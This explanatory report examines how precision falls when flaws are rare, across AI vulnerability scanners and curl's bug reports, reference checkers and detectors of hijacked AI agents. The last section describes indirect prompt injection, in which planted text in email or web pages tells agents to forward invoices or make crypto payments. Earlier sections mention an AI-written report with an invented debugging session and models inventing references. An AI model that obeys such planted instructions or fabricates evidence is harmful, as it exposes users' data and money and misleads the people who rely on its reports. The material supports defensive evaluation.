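| Right on both | 2% | 13% | 23% |
| Flagged both | 8% | 54% | 26% |
| Flagged neither | 88% | 24% | 26% |
| Flagged only the repaired one | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| Hit rate | 10% | 67% | 49% |
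| False-alarm rate | 9% | 63% | 51% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing. That is true of the share of pairs it got right, but the comparison is a little unfair because getting a pair right requires giving its two functions different answers. Random guesses differ about half the time, while GPT-4's answers differed in only 21% of pairs. In those pairs it was right 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. It would still have been useless to a programmer, since it flagged 63% of the functions that had already been repaired.

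The task may have been impossible for some functions. Whether a function is safe can depend on whether another part of the program has already checked its inputs, and a model given only the function doesn't have that information. Ding and colleagues recommended giving models more context. *Learning to Focus* (2025) took this approach with a method that selects relevant context for the model, and also used PrimeVul for testing.

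These scores are now out of date. By 2026, AI tools could examine whole projects and often supplied a test that triggered the suspected bug. A score on isolated functions gives little evidence of how well such tools work, and the people who receive the tools' bug reports have better evidence.

### What curl's maintainers received

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures on the security reports that the project gets. From 2019 it paid a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them.

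By then AI was making the scheme hard to run. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) examines one of the AI slop reports in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the reporter had made up the debugging session offered as proof.

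Even invalid reports were slow to check. The project's security team had seven members, and Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of them. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

In March the curl project returned to HackerOne, the website where it had previously received reports. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), nearly all the reports now involved AI, but most were of very high quality. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring. He rejected calls to ignore AI-written reports because some describe real vulnerabilities, and ignoring those would leave users exposed.

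The share of confirmed vulnerabilities nevertheless stayed low.

| Reports | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, first half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| All reports, one week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

The April figure comes from *Daniel's week*, April 11, 2026, a regular letter by Stenberg, and the May figure from *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The Mythos report had labeled all five of its findings "confirmed". After several hours of work, the curl team judged one to be a vulnerability and another an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

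The November batch was the largest, with 45 claims. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg sorts them into five vulnerabilities, 36 findings that were "just bugs", three that were not bugs and one that was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last claim would have created the vulnerability it described.

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind. Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, up from about 43% of reports earlier in 2026.

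The project had also recently decided to treat more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, which lowers precision without any change to the scanner. The 11% therefore can't be compared fairly with earlier figures.

A rising number of reports can overwhelm a team even if precision stays the same. In May 2026, curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In October, it received about ten a day for a weekend and the days after it (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). Even at two hours each, assessing them would take 20 hours a day.

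In response, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26 people should report problems of low or medium severity where anyone can read and discuss them. Over 90% of earlier reports had quickly proved to be below high severity. After the November batch, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider its place in the scanning programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

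He had a much better experience with the security company Aisle, whose AI tools and engineers had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reported "nothing but positive experiences" and credited a team of skilled people who stood behind the findings. If that team discarded weak findings before sending anything, Aisle's staff, rather than curl's maintainers, spent time on the false alarms.

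### Alarms that a test can confirm

Low precision matters much less if a computer can check the claims. For example, if the claim is that a program crashes on a specific input, a computer can run the program on that input to test it. Rejecting a false claim then takes a few seconds of computing time, and no person has to read it.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims about flaws in a program and only 20 are true, a precision of 2%. Each claim comes with a test, and a person reviews only the claims whose tests succeed. If the tests succeed for 18 of the true claims and one in a thousand of the false ones, the person reviews about 19 claims, 18 of them true. Precision rises to about 95%, but two flaws are missed. Requiring two network detectors to agree gave a smaller gain when both raised false alarms on the same harmless events. A test that runs the program is less likely to be wrong in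 the same cases as the model, because the model's output doesn't affect whether the program crashes.

Entrants in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had to write systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, covers seven finalist teams. DARPA reports that the teams identified 86% of the vulnerabilities in the final, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The 86% seems to combine all the teams' results, so it is not the hit rate of any one system.

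The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), the contest's organisers, sets out what each success was worth:

- A system earned up to 2 points for an input that reliably crashed the program.
- It earned up to 6 points for a repair that removed a vulnerability and kept the program working.
- It earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether somebody else's report of a flaw was true.
- It could earn a bonus for correctly matching these items with one another, and lose points for matching them wrongly.

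The points for each success fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied a system's total on each task by

$$1-(1-r)^4,$$

where $r$ is the share of its submissions that were accurate. An input that failed to crash the program counted as inaccurate, as did a repair that fixed nothing or a wrong judgement about a report. A repair that broke some other function of the program did not, because programmers routinely revise a repair after a failed test.

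This multiplier is lenient. A system with half its submissions wrong keeps 94% of its points, one with three quarters wrong keeps 68%, and one with nine tenths wrong keeps 34%. The guide says the multiplier should cancel whatever a system gains from inaccurate submissions, but it doesn't always. Suppose a system has ten inputs that work, worth 20 points if time is ignored, and adds ten guesses, one of which works. The total rises to 22 points and the multiplier falls to 0.96, for a score of 21.1, which is 1.1 points higher than without the guesses.

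Lenient scoring makes sense when machines handle the wrong submissions. A maintainer who had to read them would want a harsher rule.

The rule also doesn't penalize false claims about clean code. If a program contained no vulnerabilities, a system could earn no points for finding or repairing them, so the multiplier would have nothing to reduce. A system that made a hundred false claims would score zero, the same as one that correctly made none.

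Systems were rewarded for recognising that nothing was wrong only when they judged reports. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that the organisers sent entrants warnings in the format that code-analysis tools use, and that some were false. Rejecting a false warning earned as much as accepting a true one, but this was at most 1 point, compared with 8 for finding and repairing a vulnerability.

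### Where a test cannot settle the matter

A crash proves that a program has a bug, but not that the bug is a vulnerability. The contest could count a reproducible crash as a success by rule, but curl's maintainers have to judge each report. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, describes how each report starts out labeled as needing assessment. The maintainers then give it a severity or mark it as not a vulnerability, and they may change their minds if somebody makes a convincing case.

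The 45 reports in the November batch came with tests that reproduced the problem, but only five were vulnerabilities. The tests could show that a bug was real, but the maintainers still had to work out whether it mattered, which is the slow part. Stenberg estimated in his October slides that this takes hours to days per issue, and longer for better reports. Even a good test can't make a documented limitation a flaw, and three of the five Mythos findings were documented limitations.

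A test included with a report helps maintainers only if they run it themselves or on a computer they control. A description of the test isn't enough, since the invented report's made-up debugging session made it look like a report with proof attached.

Repairs are harder to confirm than crashes. Team Atlanta, one of the finalists, checked each repair by running the crashing input again, but described a repair that passed as only "likely correct". A repair can stop the crash without fixing its cause. The contest could also supply tests of the program's other functions, which catch some bad repairs.

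Running a test cannot settle many other claims. A computer can redo a calculation, but ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error, and whether a step needs one is partly a matter of opinion. A reference checker can look up a title, but failing to find it does not prove that the work does not exist.

A test can show that a claimed bug exists, but no single run of a program can show that it has none, so a detector's report of no bugs can't be confirmed this way. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg reported that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Aisle then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that this led to six vulnerabilities within days. Aisle sells this service and had an incentive to publicise the result, but curl was plainly not yet a clean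 case when the other two tools found nothing more.

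## Checking papers for invented references

Language models sometimes write convincing references to papers that don't exist, and authors who copy them without checking put them into the scientific record. A reference checker searches databases for each cited work, or asks a language model whether the work exists, and flags the reference if something seems wrong. Nearly all references in a typical paper are to real works, and these are the clean cases.

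### The NeurIPS and ICLR checks

GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references from 53 (1.1%) of these papers in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. One reference is to a real paper but lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith".

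Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the software flags any reference it can't find or can only partly match, and a member of staff then checks each flag. GPTZero says the tool is more than 99% accurate. At 50 references per paper, the 4,841 papers contain about 242,000 references, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms. The 100 published cases are 0.04% of all references. GPTZero says it found hundreds and may have missed others, but the true share of invented references is probably well below 1%.

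GPTZero did much worse in a rival's test. CiteAudit's makers tested several reference checkers, including their own, on 467 invented references from published papers and 2,889 genuine ones. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPTZero wrongly flagged 1,358 of the genuine references, or 47%. CiteAudit found every invented reference and wrongly flagged 100 genuine ones, or 3.5%. Both sets of figures come from groups with a tool to promote, and the two groups may have defined a correct reference differently.

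ICLR (2026) describes its own automated check of submissions to its 2026 conference, which extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The system had "a significant false positive rate" and, for example, flagged references to real papers when authors had translated non-English titles into English. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers, therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

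ICLR does not report how many alarms its system raised or what share of them were false, so the system's precision is unknown. It does report that it rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds, and that the number was high partly because of the reference check.

Because a conference rejects whole papers, one false alarm among 50 references is enough to put an honest author under suspicion. If errors are independent, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references would flag 39% of papers whose 50 references are all real. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag 92% of them.

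### How HALLMARK tests reference checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 references, 1,036 valid and 1,490 (59%) flawed. Most of the valid ones describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. A reference qualified only if at least two databases listed its title and its other details passed similar checks.

Kim and colleagues made most of the flawed references by changing details of real ones. They also had a language model invent some, wrote others by hand to fool checkers, and collected 108 from real incidents. They sorted the errors into 14 types by how much work a person would need to do to find them.

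| Work needed | Types of error |
|---|---|
| One quick check | Identifier (DOI) that leads nowhere; invented journal or conference; placeholder authors; year in the future |
| Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title; wrong conference; wrong authors; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with other details invented; details merged from several papers; authors left out |
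| Careful searching | Title changed by a word or two; wholly invented but realistic reference; preprint with the wrong conference and year |

The main results cover 1,119 of the references, 54% of them flawed. Twelve language models judged each reference from memory. Kim and colleagues also tested a program that only checks whether the DOI works, several models with access to databases, and their own checker, bibtex-updater.

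### Higher F1 but lower precision

GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of flawed references and 41.1% of valid ones. Its precision on the test (the share of flagged references that were flawed) was 71%. In a set of 10,000 references where 2% were flawed, it would find about 167 of the 200 flawed references but also flag about 4,028 valid ones, so its precision would be 4%.

The table gives the same calculation for other checkers, along with a prevalence of 0.1%.

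| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | F1 on the test | Precision on the test | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.893 | 87% | 10% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.766 | 71% | 4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.727 | 61% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.627 | 92% | 16% | 0.9% |
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 0.347 | 86% | 9% | 0.5% |

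Sonnet has a far higher F1 than Gemini on the test, but a smaller share of its alarms would be correct at a conference. Its F1 is higher on the test because it finds nearly twice as many flawed references, and the test has few valid ones to flag by mistake. If 2% of references were flawed, the same hit rates and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of 0.24 for Gemini and 0.19 for Sonnet. Sonnet has the higher F1 only when more than about 6.5% of references are flawed.

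Sonnet may still be the better choice for a conference with enough reviewers. In the set of 10,000, Gemini would find 95 of the 200 flawed references and raise 490 false alarms, while Sonnet would find 183 and raise 1,578. Reviewers using Sonnet would have to check about 12 more false alarms for each additional flawed reference it found.

Kim and colleagues call 2% a realistic prevalence, but they also report a rate indistinguishable from zero in real submissions. Going by the NeurIPS audit, 0.1% may be closer. At that prevalence, even Gemini would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

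### Real references that look invented

The valid references in HALLMARK are probably easier to recognize as valid than those in a new paper. They had to appear in databases to be included, so the test leaves out many obscure works and awkward records of the kind that caused ICLR's false alarms. Most of HALLMARK's valid references are also old enough for the models to have seen them in training.

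When Kim and colleagues tested papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. Many of the models seem to treat unfamiliar papers as invented. The main benchmark also includes 35 genuine preprints from February 2026, and 15 of 18 checkers flagged all of them. These hard negatives matter because research papers often cite very recent work.

False alarms also varied by conference. Averaged over the 18 checkers, the false-alarm rate was 44% for papers from ICML, another machine-learning conference, and 9% for papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Every valid CVPR reference in the public data has a DOI, while none of the valid ICML references do. An author can therefore face more suspicion just for citing papers from a conference that doesn't issue DOIs.

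The same model's false-alarm rate can change over time. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same instructions and references. Its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, while its hit rate rose from 75% to 91%. At 2% prevalence, its precision would have been 18% in May, higher than Gemini's, but 11% in September. A conference that picks a checker from a published table should measure the checker's false-alarm rate again before using it.

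### What database lookups changed

Letting a model search databases can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference, its hit rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Precision at 2% prevalence stayed at about 4%. Sonnet did worse when it could call bibtex-updater, with its false-alarm rate rising from 12.7% to 43.1%. Both rates were measured with the May version of the model.

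The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup failed to find it. Real papers are often missing from at least one database, so each extra lookup adds another chance of a false alarm.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation without a language model by searching three databases for every title and applying three fixed rules to the results.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
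|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2% |
| Most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9% |

With the same lookups, raising an alarm only when all three failed cut the false-alarm rate to a fifteenth. But this rule missed three quarters of the flawed references, because many of them have a real title but an error elsewhere. A better rule would also raise an alarm when a database record contradicts the reference.

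False alarms were much rarer when the real works were easy to find. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on a separate set of references that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews, compared with 47% on the main test. The valid references in that set were all journal articles, and the databases covered most of them well.

### The two-stage check

Kim and colleagues got their best results with a two-stage check. First, bibtex-updater compares each reference with database records and labels it valid, flawed or uncertain. Then a language model that can run lookups examines only the uncertain ones.

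Of the 1,119 references, bibtex-updater labelled 498 valid and 384 flawed, and passed the other 237 to Sonnet. Sonnet labelled 151 of those flawed and 2 valid, and left 84 undecided. When the undecided ones count as alarms, the combined check has a hit rate of 99.0% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. If 2% of references were flawed, its precision would be 35%, more than three times that of Sonnet alone.

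These counts suggest that the language model contributed very little. Flagging all 237 uncertain references without using Sonnet would have given the same result for all but two of them. GPT-5.1, used in the same role, did slightly worse than flagging them all. It cleared 11 references, and the published rates imply that at least 10 of those were flawed.

The first stage accounted for nearly all of the performance because it confirmed about 96% of the valid references. More than 90% of what it passed on was flawed, so the model had few valid references to flag by mistake. At a real conference, most of the uncertain references would be valid, and the second stage would matter much more. A test on biomedical papers gives some idea of this, because bibtex-updater couldn't decide on 71% of the valid references there. Adding Sonnet settled all of them, but the combined false-alarm rate was 18.9%,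 which gives a precision of about 10% at 2% prevalence.

Kim and colleagues warn that they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so its results and those of the two-stage check are an upper bound. They left both tools out of their ranking of independent tools. The benchmark's error types partly match the program's checks. The selection of valid references also favours the program, since it searches databases and every valid reference is known to be in them.

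Some evidence suggests that bibtex-updater isn't just reproducing the benchmark's labels. An audit found 52 real papers that Kim and colleagues had wrongly labelled as flawed, and the program had judged 40 of them valid. A majority vote of three language models got only a third of them right.

### When a real paper counts as invented

One reference on GPTZero's list cites a real paper but leaves out two authors, adds another, and names the wrong conference and year. A reader could still find the paper from its title. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that such errors don't necessarily invalidate the citing paper's content, since an author may have given a language model a partial reference and asked it to fill in the rest.

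Conferences disagree on whether this kind of reference counts as invented. Kim and colleagues compared their rules:

- ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as invented only if no document with a similar title exists. A wrong conference, a swapped author list or a few missing authors don't count.
- ICLR's account covers both documents that don't exist and "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".
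- ACL, a conference on language processing, rejects papers for invented references but doesn't define them.

*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* also counts a reference as hallucinated if the source is real but doesn't support the claim. HALLMARK can't test for that, because it covers only bibliographic details.

Kim and colleagues rescored the checkers on a separate set of 831 references to find out how much the definition matters. They changed how they treated four types of error in which the cited paper exists: a wrong conference, a preprint cited as a conference paper, missing authors, and a preprint with the wrong conference and year. These four types account for 27% of the flawed references in the set. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which use all four outcomes and range from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.

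| Checker | Four types count as flawed | Four types left out | Four types count as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage check with Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |

The two-stage check leads by a wide margin under the first definition, but bibtex-updater comes first when the four types count as clean. The two-stage check flags 99% of references of these types and bibtex-updater flags 60%, so counting them as clean turns more of the two-stage check's hits into false alarms than bibtex-updater's.

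The definition can affect precision even more. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 references are wholly invented, another 500 cite real papers with one of these four errors, and the rest are correct. At the rates measured on this set, the two-stage check would flag about 198 of the invented references, 497 of those with errors and 539 of the correct ones. These same alarms give a precision of 56% if the 500 count as flawed and 16% if they count as clean.

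ICML's rule would probably change the scores further. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that don't exist, but they made many of these references by altering a single detail of a real one. They changed only the DOI or the authors in some, and made a small change to the title in others, such as removing the hyphen from "self-supervised". A checker that ignored the missing hyphen would lose points on HALLMARK, although few area chairs would want it flagged.

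## Detecting hijacked AI agents

An AI *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email program, a web browser or a payment service. The model requests a tool call, the tool runs, and its output comes back as text. An attacker who can get words into that output can try to redirect the agent. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email when one message contains a line telling it to forward all invoices to an outside address. The user's request and the attacker's line both reach the model as text, and it may act on both.

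CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this *agent hijacking*. It warns that a hijacked agent could send out the user's private data or run malicious code. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

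A hijacked agent can carry out the attacker's instructions only by calling tools, so detectors examine the record of those calls, known as the *trace*. The trace lists each call in order, with the tool's name, the inputs the model supplied (such as a recipient and a message) and the output. A detector scores the trace, and an analyst reads any session that raises an alarm. Each session is one case, and it is clean if nobody hijacked it.

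### What eleven evaluations tested

In October 2026, Mahmoud Abbasi, Juan Núñez and Amin Shahraki published *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, an audit of eleven evaluations of these detectors. They found the evaluations through targeted searches and acknowledge that they may have missed others. In the test sets with both flawed and clean cases, 16% to 86% of cases were flawed. None of the evaluations varied that share to see what happens when attacks are rarer. Only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC.

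A detector that flags every session would have a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.93 on the test set with the most attacks. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 2% and its F1 would be 0.04.

Nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack. Abbasi and colleagues assume it is small and calculate results for prevalences from 1% to 10%. Most of their main figures are for an assumed prevalence of 2%.

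### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

The paper's own experiment used AgentDrift, a public collection of 12,536 artificial sessions generated by a language model. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. Attackers succeed in 5,536 sessions and fail in 1,500. Another 4,000 are ordinary clean sessions, and the remaining 1,500 are hard negatives, which are harmless but look like attacks. For example, a session could be a hard negative if the user really does want the agent to forward invoices to an outside accountant.

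Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on 8,775 of these sessions. They set each detector's threshold at the level that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached, and did not adjust it afterwards. This is stricter than choosing the threshold that works best on the test data, which evaluators of time-series detectors often do. The main test had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 clean ones. They scored the failed attacks separately.

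| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the number of calls and the length of the outputs | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | The same features and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | The same features and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
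| Text model | All the words in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) |

The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879, which many readers would consider good. In 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, it would catch about 15 hijacks and raise about 188 false alarms, or 12.2 false alarms for each true one. On the test set, where half of the sessions are hijacked, the same model at the same threshold has a precision of 80%. If only one session in a thousand were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

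Axelsson made the same argument about intrusion into computer networks. The sequence model does much better because its false-alarm rate is about a quarter of the combined model's, but three out of four of its alarms would still be false.

The text model's near-perfect score reflects a fault in the data. The program that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each type of session, so the wording differs between types. The string "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary clean sessions used for training but in 5% of the hijacked ones. A detector can score well by learning such differences without learning anything about hijacking, much as the packet-counting rule did well on network data for the wrong reason.

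### How the mix of clean cases changes precision

The combined model's false-alarm rate of 19.2% is an average over two very different groups. The model flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. The test contained 600 ordinary clean sessions and 225 hard negatives, so hard negatives made up 27% of its clean cases. If $m$ is the share of clean cases that are hard negatives, the overall false-alarm rate is

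$$f = (1-m)\times 0.118 + m \times 0.387.$$

The table shows how this affects precision when prevalence stays at 2% and the hit rate at 77.1%. Abbasi and colleagues report the rows for 0%, 27% and 100%, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Hard negatives among clean cases | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | False alarms per true one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 116 | 7.5 | 11.7% |
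| 10% | 14.5% | 142 | 9.2 | 9.8% |
| 27% (the test set) | 19.2% | 188 | 12.2 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 25.3% | 247 | 16.0 | 5.9% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 379 | 24.6 | 3.9% |

The detector, threshold, attacks and prevalence are the same in every row, yet precision falls by two thirds. An evaluator who reports only the average false-alarm rate has therefore made a choice that readers can't see. The 27% figure comes from how AgentDrift was put together. A company whose staff often send documents to outside addresses might have many more hard negatives, and one whose agents only answer questions about a handbook might have almost none.

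Abbasi and colleagues' own numbers don't quite support the claim that the mix of easy and hard negatives matters as much as prevalence. Going from no hard negatives to only hard negatives lowers precision as much as a fall in prevalence from 2% to about 0.6%. Prevalence has a larger effect over the full range they consider, with the combined model's precision falling from 31% at 10% prevalence to 4% at 1%. But evaluators of rare flaws know that prevalence matters, and they seldom think to report the mix.

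AUROC also depends on the mix of clean sessions, although it doesn't depend on prevalence. It compares random hijacked sessions with random clean ones, so the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROC against ordinary sessions and the AUROC against hard negatives, weighted by the number of each. Adding clean sessions that are easy to recognise to a test set can therefore raise a detector's AUROC.

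It is also unclear whether a session counts as clean when the attacker's text reached the agent but the attack failed. The combined model flagged 21.8% of these sessions. Those flags are false alarms to an analyst looking for damage, but hits to one who wants to know about every attempt. The security centre described earlier had the same problem with the 27% of its alarms that came from unsuccessful attacks on its network.

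### Tools the detector has never seen

Organisations keep giving their agents new tools, so agents will often use tools that were not in a detector's training data. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test sessions, so the detectors treated those tools as unknown. They hid more names step by step until every tool was unknown.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False-alarm rate, all familiar | False-alarm rate, none familiar |
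|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence model trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

When none of the tools are familiar, the sequence model goes from the lowest false-alarm rate of the three original models to the highest. It would raise more than 700 false alarms in 1,000 sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision could not exceed 2.7%, even if it caught every hijack. The behaviour model, which looked worst on the ordinary test, ranks sessions best of the three. The models' order had already begun to change when about half of the tool calls were to unfamiliar tools.

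This happens because training did not prepare these models for unknown tools. The sequence model has a special input for unknown tools, but no training session contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned a sensible value for that input. The combined model counts the agent's calls to each known tool. In a session with only new tools, every count is zero, which was rare in training. Those zeros alone multiply the model's estimated odds of a hijack by between five and seven.

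Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed the sequence model's false-alarm rate (last row). Performance on familiar tools did not drop, but the model still ranked sessions less well when every tool was new.

Thresholds can also fail when a detector has no such gap in its training. Abbasi and colleagues built another detector, here called the step model, which uses an existing language model to turn the text of each step into a list of numbers, so it can process a new tool's name like any other text. They tested it on each of AgentDrift's five subject areas after training it on the other four, so the tools in the test were all new. It still ranked sessions well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, but its threshold was wrong in every area. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% on medical, coding and web sessions, and the hit rate fell from 80% to 35%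 in banking and 62% in email.

The scores in each area had all shifted together, up in some areas and down in others. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An analyst would notice an upward shift at once from the flood of alarms, but would notice a downward shift only much later, from the hijacks that the detector missed.

Resetting the threshold on local data helps only partly. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabeled sessions from the new area to choose a threshold that restored the usual share of alarms. The combined model's average false-alarm rate fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed a prevalence of 2%, the same method cut the sequence model's hit rate to between 12% and 27%. A team can always restore the usual share of alarms this way, but doing so doesn't improve the detector's poor ranking of the sessions.

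AgentDrift is an extreme test because its five areas have no tools in common. In a similar experiment on recorded sessions from real agents, the behaviour model did not consistently outperform the combined model.

### A monitor that needed no training

The recorded sessions come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tools' output. Abbasi and colleagues used sessions from five language models, 2,294 of them hijacked and only 392 clean.

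Every detector trained on AgentDrift was close to guessing on AgentDojo, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined model flagged 22.4% of clean sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. Training on AgentDojo itself raised the AUROC of the same types of detector to between 0.74 and 0.996. The text model was again the best, but the task was again easy because almost every attack contained one of five fixed phrases. A rule that searched for those phrases scored 0.998.

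The tests also included AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall security software. It consists of written instructions for a language model and needs no training on either benchmark. After each step, the language model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It never receives the tools' output, so it can't recognize an attack by the attacker's phrases. The monitor flags a session if it flags any step.

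Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two underlying models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Benchmark | Underlying model | AUROC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

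On AgentDojo the two versions rank sessions equally well, but the Llama version raises more than four times as many false alarms. At 2% prevalence, nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. The Claude version's precision is better but uncertain. Its false-alarm rate of 3.8% is based on about 15 false alarms in 392 clean sessions, and the 95% interval for its precision is 20% to 59%. Some of those false alarms occurred because the software flags a step whenever the underlying model refuses to answer. Without the refusals, the false-alarm rate would be 2.8%.

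If a single flagged step is enough to flag a whole session, longer sessions are more likely to raise false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of clean sessions with ten steps. Papers with long reference lists have the same problem.

Claude's advantage disappears on AgentDrift, where it has the higher false-alarm rate, so a team that chose Claude because of the AgentDojo result could be badly disappointed. Neither benchmark is a neutral test of the monitor. Meta may have refined the monitor's instructions with AgentDojo in mind, and a Llama model generated AgentDrift, which could help the Llama version.

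### The dispute over AUROC and average precision

Abbasi and colleagues report both AUROC and average precision because researchers disagree about which is better when flaws are rare. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Average precision is close to AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the hit rate.

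Davis and Goadrich (2006) argued in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that ROC curves can make a detector look too good when flaws are rare. If there are very many clean cases, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false-alarm rate but sharply lowers precision. They also proved that a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information for a given test set. If one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either.

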